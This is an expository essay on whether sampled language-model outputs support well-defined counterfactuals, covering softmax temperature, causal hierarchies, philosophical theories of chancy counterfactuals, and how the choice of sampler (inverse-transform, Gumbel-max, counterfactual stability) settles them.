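# Whether temperature sampling gives language models well-defined counterfactuals about their own answers

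## How a sampled answer is produced

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one piece at a time. For each piece, the model computes how probable every candidate is, and a random draw then picks one. In temperature sampling, the common form of this procedure, a setting called the temperature controls how often the draw picks something other than the most likely candidate. Because of the draw, the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose someone asks a model whether to accept a job offer and it answers "yes". If they rerun the prompt until it answers "no", does that show what would have happened had the model answered "no" the first time?

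Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, represents a language model without randomness as a function, Y = f(X), with one output Y for each prompt X. If such a model answers "yes" to the job-offer prompt, it does so on every run. To get a "no", an investigator has to change the prompt or the model, and whatever follows may come from that change and have little to do with the "no". Random decoding seems to solve this problem, because the same model given the same prompt answers "no" in some share of the runs. This closely resembles an experiment in which a lottery assigns the answer. How much we can learn from those runs about the original one depends on what they have in common with it, and to determine that we need to know how the model produces an answer.

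### One token at a time

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and a few special markers. Each token has its own number in a fixed vocabulary. In slides on text generation, Raschka (2026) uses the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which becomes the five numbers 785, 6722, 315, 9856 and 374. A computation and then a draw from the vocabulary produce 19846, the number for "Berlin".

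A neural network does the computation. It reads the whole sequence so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, write the step out: the network condenses the text into a vector, and a matrix and a bias term turn that vector into one logit per token. A formula with the name softmax then converts logits into probabilities. If z(i) is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

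p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each score positive, and the division makes them add up to 1.

Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They sum to 11.11, so A gets 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. The other temperatures work the same way, with each logit first divided by T:

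| Token | Logit | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| B | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| C | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Tokens keep the same ranking at every temperature above zero, but the ratios between their probabilities change. A token with a lead of one logit is about 7.4 times as likely as its rival at temperature 0.5, 2.7 times at temperature 1 and 1.6 times at temperature 2. Token C is rarely drawn at temperature 0.5 but appears in almost a fifth of draws at temperature 2.

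A separate piece of code, the sampler, draws the token. One simple sampler generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks A if the number falls below 0.67, B if it falls between 0.67 and 0.91, and C otherwise. Other samplers produce the same probabilities by different methods, and these methods can imply different counterfactuals. The program appends the chosen token to the text, and the longer text becomes the network's next input. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe this same loop, in which the network supplies a distribution and the sampler draws from it, repeating until the sampler draws a special token that ends the answer.

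Each sampled token is fed back into the network, so an early draw affects the probabilities of all later tokens. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end marker, and it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If each of ten steps had the three logits above, the answer made up of the most probable token at each step would appear in about a quarter of runs at temperature 0.5, fewer than 2 percent at temperature 1, and about one in a thousand at temperature 2. An answer of several paragraphs will probably never recur word for word. The probability that a model "would have said no" is therefore the sum of the probabilities of many different texts that mean no.

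### The settings around the draw

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs always take the token with the largest logit instead. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, does this for any temperature below 0.00001. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold p, and rescales in the same way.

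In the three-token example at temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 removes C and leaves A with 0.73 and B with 0.27. A top-p threshold of 0.9 does the same, because A and B together reach 0.91. At temperature 2 they reach only 0.81, so top-p keeps C. The two settings interact this way in vLLM, which applies the temperature before the cut-offs. The cut-offs can reduce C's probability to exactly zero, which a positive temperature alone never does. OLMo-core, code from the research institute Ai2, implements top-k by setting the logits of the excluded tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into zero. Further runs will then never produce C at that point, so "it might have said C" is false of that model under those settings, even though the network gave C a reasonable score.

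The phrase "what the model might have said" has no definite meaning until someone states the temperature and the cut-offs. Beckers goes further and says that different settings ["effectively correspond to different LLMs"](). With the same network and the same prompt, C has a chance of one in sixty at one temperature and nearly one in five at another.

On many of the strongest commercial models, users no longer choose these settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probabilities from their requests whenever reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra has no option to turn reasoning off. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that the sampling parameters can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any non-default value, according to Anthropic. Outside researchers therefore see answers at whatever settings the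 company picked. When a model reasons before it answers, it also samples the tokens of its reasoning, so the probability of a "yes" is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have ended in "yes".

### Distribution, answer, noise and redraws

Discussions of what a model "would say" tend to conflate four things. The output distribution is the full set of probabilities that the model and its settings give to every possible answer to a prompt. It exists before any draw. The network computes one next-token distribution at a time and never lists the output distribution in full, but the next-token distributions determine it completely. The realized answer is the one text produced on a given occasion. The sampling noise is the particular random numbers the sampler used to produce that text. Redraws are new answers to the same prompt, each sampled with fresh noise.

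The noise is the easiest of these to overlook because users never see it, but it is the only source of randomness. In Ravfogel and colleagues' model, the same network, prompt, settings and random numbers always produce the same text. The "yes" about the job offer was one of many possible answers under the output distribution, but the only possible one given the noise on that occasion.

Text watermarking illustrates that the noise comes from the sampler, not the network. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced that text from future Claude models would carry a watermark, a hidden pattern that helps estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write it. On Raschka's reading of the company's materials, a secret key and the most recent tokens seed pseudorandom scores that influence the choice among likely tokens. These scores are applied after the network has computed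 its logits. Anyone who holds the key can partly predict the "random" part of the answer.

Redraws are evidence about the output distribution. If "no" has a probability of 0.24, its share of a hundred redraws will usually be between 16 and 32 percent, and its share of ten thousand will usually be within about a percentage point of 24 percent. Beckers points out that estimating the distribution by repeated runs is practical when few answers are possible, as with yes/no or multiple-choice questions, and hopeless when the distribution spreads over a huge range of texts. But even a perfect estimate would not reveal the random noise used in sampling the first answer, because the estimate would be the same if the first answer had been "no".

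### Seeing, doing and imagining

The study of causation has a standard way to describe the difference between a distribution and a single occasion. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what one observation indicates about another, as when a symptom points to a disease. It is written P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x holds. Intervention concerns what happens if someone acts, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. It is written P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that someone set x from outside. The third level, the counterfactual, concerns a particular case that has already happened, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Pearl writes P(y_x | x′, y′) for the probability that y would have occurred had X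 been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still uses this scheme and labels the levels seeing, doing and imagining.

In Pearl's causal hierarchy, answers at a higher level settle questions at the lower ones, but not the reverse. Pearl's reason is that an experimenter cannot rerun a trial without the drug on patients who have already received it. A controlled trial gives the recovery rate under each treatment. This is an interventional distribution, which describes what happens after a change, without regard to any particular past case. A counterfactual distribution also takes into account what happened in a particular case.

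Language models are easier to investigate than patients because the network does not age or heal between runs and the prompt can be kept identical. If the sampling noise was also recorded, the investigator can rerun the original occasion, which is never possible with a patient's illness. Without that record, the investigator can only draw new samples, much as a clinical trial has to use new patients.

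Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that is asked about its favourite colour. The original answer is blue, and the next sentence is "It is the color of the sea." When the sampler keeps the answer up to the word "blue" and generates the rest again with fresh noise, the text in their example continues "Thanks for asking. Do you also like it?" When "purple" replaces "blue" and the noise is again fresh, the continuation is "Thanks for asking. What is your favorite?" When "purple" replaces "blue" but the sampler reuses the noise from the original answer, the continuation is "It is the color of lavender."

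In the regenerated blue version, the colour stayed the same but the remark about the sea still vanished, so fresh noise was enough to remove it. Comparing only the original with the first purple version therefore can't establish that the change of colour replaced the remark with a polite question. Both versions with fresh noise are draws from an interventional distribution, and they show what the model tends to write after such an opening. The lavender version is an attempt at the third level. It changes one word and keeps the original noise, so that any difference in the ending is due to that word. Chatzi and colleagues think a counterfactual question requires keeping the original noise, but Beckers denies that this is required when the question is about a different prompt.

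In both purple versions, though, someone inserted the word "purple" by hand. The original network produces "blue" again given the original prompt and noise.

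## What would have to differ for the answer to be different

Suppose a user asks a model how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key, and the model refuses. Over many samples, the model complies with this request 30 percent of the time. But if the prompt, weights, settings and sampling noise all stay the same, it refuses every time. For the model to have complied, one of these would have had to be different, or someone would have had to interfere with the answer. The phrase "had the model complied" doesn't specify which.

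In a deterministic world, the laws of nature and the background conditions together fix everything that happens. Anyone who imagines a different past must therefore suppose either that something violated the laws or that the background conditions were different. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) starts from this dilemma. In the filing cabinet example, the laws are the network, its settings and the sampler's rule, and the background conditions are the prompt and the noise.

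### Three ways to get a different answer

The random noise in sampling could have been different. In a simplified case, a single random number between 0 and 1 decides the whole answer. The model refuses if the number is below 0.7 and complies otherwise, and on the actual occasion the number was 0.45. "Had it complied" then means "had the number been at least 0.7". On this reading, the counterfactual is about what tends to accompany compliance when this model, given this prompt, happens to comply. An investigator can find out by resampling many times and keeping only the compliant runs. The reasoning in those runs will often differ from the original too, because a run that ends in compliance has usually sampled reasoning that leads there.

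The answer could also differ because someone overwrote it from outside. The investigator deletes the refusal, inserts instructions for opening the cabinet and lets the conversation continue. Everything before the insertion stays in place, including the model's text expressing doubt about who owns the cabinet. This procedure suits questions about what compliance would have caused, such as whether the user would still have called a locksmith. However, the inserted text may be something the model would almost never write, especially after expressing that doubt.

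The prompt or the model could also have been different. The user might have mentioned owning the cabinet and losing the key, or the company might have trained the model to be less cautious. To find out what it would have taken for the model to comply, the investigator changes the prompt or swaps the model and compares compliance rates over many runs. A single compliant run after the change shows little, because the original model already complies with the original prompt 30 percent of the time.

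Which reading we choose can change whether the model would have helped a burglar by complying. If only the sampling noise had differed, or if someone had overwritten the refusal, the user would have been the same person, and the answer may well be yes. If the model had complied because the user owned the cabinet and said so, the answer would be no.

"Had it not refused" leaves even more open, because the model could have complied, asked who owned the cabinet, or given half the instructions. Lassiter (2025), in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, points out that when a variable has more than two possible values, negating one of them does not specify a unique intervention. Lassiter proposes preferring the scenarios that general causal knowledge makes more likely. For a language model, this suggests weighting the alternatives to a refusal by their probability in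 the output distribution. An investigator does this automatically by discarding the refusals from a set of redraws.

### Changing the conditions or changing the laws

Von Kügelgen and colleagues give exact procedures for both ways of resolving the dilemma. An interventional counterfactual, the standard kind in Pearl's framework, keeps the background conditions and breaks a law at one point. Overwriting an answer is an example. A backtracking counterfactual keeps every law and traces the difference back to changed background conditions.

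Their worked example has three equations:

X = U(X), Y = X + U(Y), Z = X + Y + U(Z).

The U terms are the background conditions. The numbers are abstract, but the structure fits the filing cabinet example if X is the prompt, Y is the answer, U(Y) is the sampling noise and Z is what the user does next. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and ask what would have happened if Y had been 3.

The interventional procedure has three steps. Abduction infers the background conditions from what happened, here U(X) = 1, U(Y) = 1 and U(Z) = −1. Action replaces the equation for Y with Y = 3. Prediction computes the other values, so X stays at 1 and Z becomes 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

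A backtracking counterfactual leaves the equation for Y alone, so X and U(Y) must now add up to 3, and infinitely many pairs do. If only the noise changes, U(Y) is 2, X is still 1 and Z is 3, exactly as under the intervention. If only the prompt changes, X is 2 and Z is 4. If they share the change equally, Z is 3.5. Changing the noise gives the same Z as overwriting the answer because the noise affects Z only through the answer. The prompt also affects Z directly, just as a user who owns the cabinet behaves differently whatever the model answers. With a real model, the two procedures agree only if the new noise starts where the answer starts. Noise that also changes the reasoning may change what the user reads, and then the two procedures give different results.

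Von Kügelgen and colleagues choose among the many solutions by adding a distribution P(u\* | u), the probability of the alternative conditions u\* given the actual conditions u. The procedure then updates on both what happened and what is supposed to have happened, sums over the actual conditions, and predicts. Normally the distribution would give more probability to conditions close to the actual ones. But they also allow P(u\* | u) = P(u\*), which they regard as an extreme view because the actual conditions then make no difference. A redraw is an example of this case, since the new noise is independent of the old. Redrawing and keeping the compliant answers is therefore a backtracking counterfactual that ignores what the noise actually was.

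This seems less extreme for sampling noise than for a patient's medical history. The closest number to 0.45 that gives a compliant answer is 0.7, but it is closest because of the order in which the sampler happens to arrange the answers. It is hard to see why that would make 0.7 the number that would have been drawn.

Some backtracking questions have no solution, because no background conditions would produce the supposed event under the existing laws. If a top-k cut-off removes every token that could begin a compliant answer, no value of the sampling noise leads to compliance on this prompt, although the answer can still be overwritten.

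People seem to use both kinds of counterfactual. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments by Gerstenberg and others in which participants were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of a counterfactual event. When asked about its effects, most did not. If people follow the same pattern with language models, they would tend to answer "what would have led the model to comply?" by searching through prompts and noise, and "what would the user have done with the instructions?" by overwriting the model's answer.

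### "Would" and "might" when the answer is a matter of chance

Suppose the user considered asking again in a new chat, with fresh noise, but never did, and the model had a 0.3 probability of complying. Is it true that if the user had asked again, the model would have complied? Philosophers have argued about sentences of this form for half a century, mostly using coin tosses as examples.

The standard theories compare possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. On David Lewis's theory, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if some world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A but without C. No second chat took place in our world, and a world where one ends in compliance seems as similar to ours as a world where one ends in refusal. If so, it is false that the model would have complied and also false that it would have refused. On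 Lewis's account, the model might have complied if and only if it is false that it would not have complied. So it is true both that the model might have complied and that it might have refused.

Robert Stalnaker's theory selects a single closest world. In that world the model either complies or doesn't, so one of "it would have complied" and "it would not have complied" has to be true. This principle is called conditional excluded middle. Lewis objected with the example of the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi. In a passage that Hannikainen quotes, Lewis denies both that Bizet would have been Italian if the two had been compatriots and that he would not have been. Stalnaker later answered that the choice of the closest world can be arbitrary. A sentence is then true only if it holds on every permissible choice, and indeterminate if it holds on some but not others. For the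 cabinet, "either it would have complied or it would have refused" is true, although neither half is determinately true.

It is natural to be 30 percent confident that the model would have complied and 70 percent confident that it would have refused. These numbers add up to 100 percent, as they should if exactly one of the two claims is true. But they fit badly with Lewis's treatment of "might", on which "it might have refused" contradicts "it would have complied". We are certain that the model might have refused, so on his treatment we should have zero confidence that it would have complied. Mandelkern (2018), in *Talking About Worlds*, takes judgments of confidence like these as support for conditional excluded middle and as evidence that "would" and "might not" are not contradictories.

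Alan Hájek's manuscript *Most Counterfactuals Are False* (2014) draws the much harsher conclusion stated in its title. Kocurek's *Does Chance Undermine Would?* reconstructs the argument from two premises. The first is that if an outcome would have had some chance of happening, then it could have happened. The second is that "it would have complied" and "it could have refused" cannot both be true. Since a refusal had a chance of 0.7, it is false that the model would have complied. The size of the chance doesn't matter, so even a one-in-a-million chance of compliance would make "it would have refused" false, and almost everything we predict in daily life has some such chance of failing.

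Hájek proposes in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* that "if A, would C" is true only if the chance of C given A was exactly 1 at a time shortly before A. Kocurek explains why requiring only a very high chance fails. Suppose 0.99 is enough, and imagine that a safety tester had sent a model 300 dangerous requests, each with an independent 0.995 chance of a refusal. Then, for each request, it is true that the model would have refused it, and it seems to follow that the model would have refused all 300. But the chance of that is 0.995 to the power 300, or about 22 percent, so at least one compliant answer was much more likely than none.

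Hájek allows that counterfactuals with a chance near 1 are still useful because they are approximately true, in the way that "France is hexagonal" is. He also allows that "if the user had asked again, it is 30 percent probable that the model would have complied" can be true without qualification, because it states the chance.

The 0.3 may not count as a chance, because samplers usually take their numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. Given the seed, compliance has a probability of 0 or 1. Hájek wants to allow for chances in deterministic worlds and quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington's remark that, even if coin tosses are deterministic, supposing that someone tossed a coin does not settle how it landed unless we also suppose exactly how they tossed it. Likewise, "if the user had asked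 again" does not specify the seed.

Kocurek accepts that the world is chancy but rejects the conclusion, partly because the two premises lead to trouble on their own. It seems harmless to say that if the user had asked again, compliance and refusal would each have had some chance. By Hájek's first premise, the model could then have complied. If it is contradictory for something to happen while there is a chance that it doesn't, then refusal had no chance in any world where the model complied. So refusal could have had no chance, which conflicts with the claim that it would have had some. If it is not contradictory, then much of the reason for thinking that "it would have complied" conflicts with a chance of refusal is gone. Kocurek holds that most ordinary counterfactuals are unsettled, like claims about tomorrow's weather, and that this does not make them false.

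Edgington holds that confidence in a counterfactual should equal the chance of its consequent given its antecedent, at a time when the antecedent was still possible. On her view, 0.3 is the correct confidence in "it would have complied", and there is no further question of whether it is true. Moss, in *Subjunctive Credences and Semantic Humility*, considers a china plate that would presumably break if dropped, though a gust of hot air might save it. According to Kocurek, Moss thinks mentioning the gust makes "it would break" improper to assert but does not make it false.

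These theories differ less about the cabinet than they seem to. All of them are compatible with the claim that a second chat would have had a 0.3 chance of ending in compliance, and redraws measure that chance. They differ on whether there is a further fact about which way the unasked chat would have gone, which no number of redraws could reveal.

### Morgenbesser's coin

The first chat did take place, though, and its noise had a definite value. A case from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser seems to show that we should keep that value when we imagine a small change to the prompt. *Morgenbesser's Coin*, by Loewenstein, gives a version in which a machine tosses a coin by a truly random process, sending a single photon towards two slits. Before Susan presses the button, Lucky bets on tails, and the bet has no influence on Susan or the machine. The coin lands heads. Most people agree at once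 that if Lucky had bet heads, he would have won.

Many theories do not easily yield this verdict. Just before the bet, the chance of heads was a half whichever way Lucky bet, so by Hájek's condition the claim is false. A common fix is to hold fixed whatever does not causally depend on the supposed change. Schaffer (2004), in *Counterfactuals, causal independence and conceptual circularity*, defends this against the worry that it is circular, since it explains counterfactuals by causation and some philosophers hope to explain causation by counterfactuals. That worry hardly arises for a language model, because anyone with the code can check whether a word in the prompt affects the random number generator.

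We can replace the bet with a greeting that makes no difference to the probabilities. The user began with "Hello" but could have begun with "Hi". If we hold the random number at 0.45, the model still refuses. If we draw a new one, it complies 30 percent of the time, and we would have to accept that "Hi" might have got the cabinet open. *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin* (Goodsell 2021) retells a lottery example from Edgington that shows how odd this is. Your rival wins against odds of a million to one. If we may not hold the draw fixed, then your rival would almost certainly have lost if you had scratched your nose a moment earlier. Similarly, if a model gave out dangerous instructions on a one-in-a-million draw, its developers could conclude that a different greeting would almost certainly have prevented it.

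The intuition supports keeping the noise fixed, but the answer can still change. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* uses the structural equation W = B × H for the coin, where B is 1 for a bet on heads, H is 1 if the coin lands heads, and W is 1 for a win. The actual values are B = 0 and H = 1. Changing B to 1 and leaving H alone gives W = 1. In the chat, the random number corresponds to H and the model's answer to W. A word that matters might move the boundary between refusal and compliance from 0.7 to 0.4, and the same random number, 0.45, would then produce compliance instead of refusal.

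Michael Slote, who first reported Morgenbesser's case in 1978, suggested that the intuition about it may simply be wrong, since the coin might have come up differently. Phillips (2007), in *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*, argues that we have the intuition because we unconsciously treat the coin as deterministic. Phillips compares two poker games. In one, the dealer uses a shuffled deck, a player folds, and the next cards would have completed a winning hand. The player is right to think "if I had stayed in, I would have won", because those cards were already on top of the deck. In the other game, a truly random device generates the cards after the betting. Phillips argues that the same thought is mistaken here, because nothing about the earlier situation determined which cards would come.

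Samplers can resemble either game. If an operator fixes the seed before the user types, the random numbers are like a shuffled deck, and the setup meets even Hájek's condition, because the chance of a refusal after "Hi" is already 1 given the seed. If a hardware device produces the noise after the prompt arrives, the second game is the better comparison. Some systems fit neither game. In the watermarking scheme that Raschka describes, the noise depends partly on recent tokens, so if a different greeting changes one token of the answer, it can also change the noise for later tokens. The noise then depends on the greeting, and Morgenbesser's coin gives no reason to hold it fixed.

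In *Out of the Closet*, Ahmed denies that the intuition depends on determinism. He argues that something causally irrelevant to an event makes no difference to it, and that if something makes no difference to an event, the event would still have happened without it. Loewenstein rejects the second claim, arguing that under true randomness any change leads to a different course of events, in which the photon may enter the other slit even though nothing caused it to.

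Ahmed also has an argument from everyday inference, about an eruption and an earthquake, that carries over to prompts. Suppose a model complied when it had only a 1 in 100 chance of doing so, the log of the prompt is lost, and we wonder whether the prompt contained a greeting, which we know to be irrelevant. If our confidence about what would have happened should follow the chances before the draw, we should be 99 percent confident that with a greeting the model would have refused. But it complied, so we should be about 99 percent confident that there was no greeting. The same reasoning also makes us 99 percent confident that there was one. So either we give up an ordinary form of inference, or it is a mistake to ignore how the draw came out. This argument seems to deserve more weight than the bare intuition about Lucky, since it does not depend on anyone's feel for random processes.

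Goodsell objects to Morgenbesser's intuition that a chance outcome would have been the same if something causally independent of it had been different. In Goodsell's example, infinitely many independent coins all land heads. By Morgenbesser's reasoning, any one coin would still have landed heads if the others had landed in a normal pattern, with infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails. But one coin cannot affect whether an infinite pattern is normal, so "the others landed normally" and "all the coins landed normally" are necessarily equivalent. If equivalent suppositions have the same consequences, each coin would still have landed heads had all the coins landed normally. There would then be no tails, which contradicts the supposition that the pattern is normal. Goodsell concludes that we should give up the intuition. However, the contradiction needs infinitely many coins, and a sampler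 uses finitely many random numbers, so a version of the intuition restricted to finite cases might survive.

Loewenstein's contrast case is more awkward for language models. Suppose Lucky had pressed the button instead of Susan. Most people hesitate to say the coin would still have landed heads, because it would have been a different toss. Yet who presses the button has no more influence on how the coin lands than the bet had, so a rule that holds fixed whatever is causally independent of the change seems to give the wrong answer. Jonathan Bennett avoids this by holding an outcome fixed only if the chain of events leading to it is unchanged, which Loewenstein considers ad hoc. A prompt is partly like the bet, because it does not influence the random number, but also partly like pressing the button, because the sampler would not have run without it.

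In *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers 2024), a variable keeps its actual value as long as its direct causes keep theirs, and otherwise its outcome is open again. Lucky's coin stays heads because the bet is not among its causes. The effect on the refusal depends on how we draw the causal model. If the noise is a separate variable, it keeps its value and settles the new answer. If the answer depends directly on the prompt and chance is part of that step, changing "Hello" to "Hi" reopens the answer. This second treatment underlies Beckers's view that a different prompt does not require the original noise. Morgenbesser's coin doesn't help us choose between the two, because the toss in that story is plainly a separate event from the bet and the winnings. In a computer, the random numbers are also real values that an operator can record, which is some reason to draw them separately.

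The two sides can at least agree on a counterfactual that specifies the chance outcomes. Phillips allows the poker player to think "if I had stayed in and those cards had fallen, I would have won". The equivalent for the chat is "if the greeting had been 'Hi' and the random numbers had been the same, the model would have refused". If the seed was recorded, anyone can test this by running the program, though the result still depends on how the sampler turns those numbers into tokens.

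## How the choice of sampler fixes the counterfactual

In the filing cabinet example, the random number was 0.45, below the boundary of 0.7, so the model seemed certain to refuse whether the user began with "Hello" or "Hi". But suppose the program adds 0.5 to the random number whenever a prompt begins with "Hi", and subtracts 1 if the sum goes over 1. The shifted number is still equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the model still complies with 30 percent of "Hi" prompts, and repeated draws would not reveal the change. But when the random number is 0.45, the program now uses 0.95 for a "Hi" prompt, and the model complies.

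Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*, give a minimal example of the same problem for causal models in general. In one model, an outcome Y always equals its noise term. In the other, Y equals the noise when X is positive and minus the noise when X is negative. The noise follows a bell curve centred on zero, so reversing its sign doesn't change how often each value occurs, and the two models generate the same data. Suppose X was 1 and Y was 2. Had X been −1, Y would have been 2 in the first model and −2 in the second. Statisticians call a counterfactual like this non-identifiable, because no amount of data can settle it.

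### The sampler as a function

Chatzi and colleagues exclude the trick with the greeting by the way they set up their causal model of token generation. In their model, each token is

T = f(D, U),

where D is the next-token distribution, U is the sampling noise and f is the sampler, the same function at every step. The prompt can influence the token only through D. So if "Hi" leaves D exactly as it was and the noise is the same, the token is the same too, whatever f is. This secures the intuition about Morgenbesser's coin for words that make no difference at all, provided that we hold the noise fixed, which is a dispute of its own. But most changes to a prompt alter D at least slightly, and then the result depends on f.

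To apply abduction, action and prediction to a token, we infer which values of the noise U would have made f produce that token from the actual distribution D, replace D with the distribution for the other prompt, and apply f to the new distribution and the inferred noise. If the program recorded its noise, we use the recorded value and the result is a single token. Otherwise, many noise values fit the observed token, and the result is a probability for each token.

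Two samplers dominate the literature. The inverse-transform sampler is the simple one already described, which uses a single random number u between 0 and 1 and a fixed order of the vocabulary:

T = the first token j for which p(1) + p(2) + … + p(j) ≥ u.

The Gumbel-max sampler gives every token a random number of its own and picks the token with the largest sum:

T = the token i with the largest value of log p(i) + g(i), where g(i) = −log(−log u(i)).

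Each u(i) is a separate draw between 0 and 1, and the double logarithm turns it into g(i), a draw from the Gumbel distribution. About nine times in ten, g(i) lies between −1.1 and 3.0. By a standard result, token i is then chosen with a probability of exactly p(i). Logits can replace the logarithms of the probabilities, since the two differ by the same amount for every token.

### Three tokens and two prompts

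Suppose the tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the actual prompt, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 under a slightly different one. The sampler drew B. What would it have drawn under the other prompt, given the same noise?

With the order A, B, C, the inverse-transform sampler assigns B the numbers from 0.5 to 0.8 under the actual prompt. Since the model answered B, u must lie in that range. Under the other prompt, B covers only 0.5 to 0.7 and C begins at 0.7, so two thirds of the range still gives B, one third gives C, and none of it gives A.

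If the vocabulary lists B first, then A, then C, drawing B means that u lies between 0 and 0.3. Under the other prompt, B covers 0 to 0.2 and A covers 0.2 to 0.7. The counterfactual answer is again B with probability two thirds, but now it is A with probability one third and cannot be C.

With Gumbel-max, the noise stays put and the log-probabilities move. B loses log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41, while C gains the same amount and A stays where it was. B therefore wins again only if it originally led A by more than 0.41 and C by more than 0.81. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, prove a formula for how often this happens. If p and q are the two distributions, the probability that token i wins under both is

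1 / (1 + Σ max(p(j)/p(i), q(j)/q(i))),

where the sum runs over all the other tokens j. For B this comes to 1/(1 + 2.5 + 1.5), or 0.2. Since B wins under the actual prompt with a probability of 0.3, the chance that it wins again is 0.2/0.3, or 2/3.

The same formula gives A's share. A wins under both prompts with probability 1/(1 + 0.6 + 0.6), or 5/11, but it has to win under the other prompt half the time. The missing 1/22 cannot come from cases where C won, because C gained on A, so it must come from cases where B won. Dividing 1/22 by 0.3, the probability that B won, gives A a share of 5/33, which leaves 2/11 for C.

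| Given that B was the actual token | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse transform, order A, B, C | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Inverse transform, order B, A, C | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Gumbel-max | 5/33 | 2/3 | 2/11 |
| Fresh draw | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Every method in the table draws A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the actual prompt and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 under the other prompt. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell which sampler the program used, however many they saw. Ravfogel and colleagues make the general point that answering counterfactual questions requires knowing the exact mechanism of the draw, while answering questions about correlations and interventions does not.

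The inverse-transform answers depend on the order of the vocabulary, which is awkward. The answer to "Could it have been A?" is yes if A is between B and C in the list and no otherwise. Token numbers are just identifiers, like 19846 for "Berlin" in Raschka's example, and someone who wonders what the model would have said is surely not asking about them.

Statisticians usually can't look up the function that produces an outcome, such as the one that turns a patient's hidden circumstances into a recovery, but a language model's sampler is a few lines of code. If we know which sampler ran, we know f, and the counterfactual for that program is as definite as the result of any other calculation. (What real software runs is a separate matter.) However, an engineer could replace one sampler with the other and change the counterfactuals of every later answer without changing any probabilities, so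 several researchers have looked for a reason to prefer one f over the rest.

### Counterfactual stability

The most influential proposal comes from medicine. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) asked which patients with sepsis would have fared differently if an algorithm had chosen their treatment. They noticed that some samplers give answers that seem plainly wrong.

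In their example, an action leads to one of four outcomes with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. A different action would change these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Outcome 2 occurred, and an inverse-transform sampler lists the outcomes in numerical order, so its uniform random number u lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the other action, outcome 2 covers the range from 0 to 0.25, and outcome 3 covers the range from 0.25 to 0.5, where u lies. The sampler therefore implies that outcome 3 would certainly have occurred, even though the other action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 exactly as likely. If the list puts outcome 4 before outcome 3, the sampler instead implies outcome 4, which the other action does make more likely.

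Oberst and Sontag exclude the odd verdict with a condition they call counterfactual stability. If the sampler drew token i under p, it may switch to token j under q only if

q(j)/p(j) > q(i)/p(i).

This condition means that the outcome can change only to one whose probability rose by a larger factor than the original outcome's, or fell by a smaller one. Gumbel-max always meets it. Token j originally had a lower score (log-probability plus noise) than the sampled token i, so with the noise held fixed, j can overtake i only if its log-probability rises by more or falls by less.

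When there are only two tokens, stability determines the counterfactual. Chatzi and colleagues imagine that A's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and B's falls from 0.4 to 0.3. A stable sampler that drew A draws A again. If it drew B, it draws B again with probability 0.3/0.4, because all of B's new probability must come from cases where it drew B before. Oberst and Sontag prove that for two outcomes their stability condition implies monotonicity, an older assumption that statisticians already used to determine counterfactuals of this kind.

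With three tokens, stability does not fully determine the counterfactual. In the A, B, C example, A and C both gain probability relative to B under the other prompt, so stability allows a draw of B to change to either of them, but it does not allow a draw of A or C to change to B. Every draw that gives B under the other prompt must therefore have given B originally. B's probability falls from 0.3 to 0.2, so an original B stays B with probability 0.2/0.3, or 2/3, which is why B has the same probability in the first three rows of the table. Stability leaves open how A and C divide the remaining third. For this pair of prompts, both inverse-transform orders are as stable as Gumbel-max, but one gives A the whole third and the other gives it all to C.

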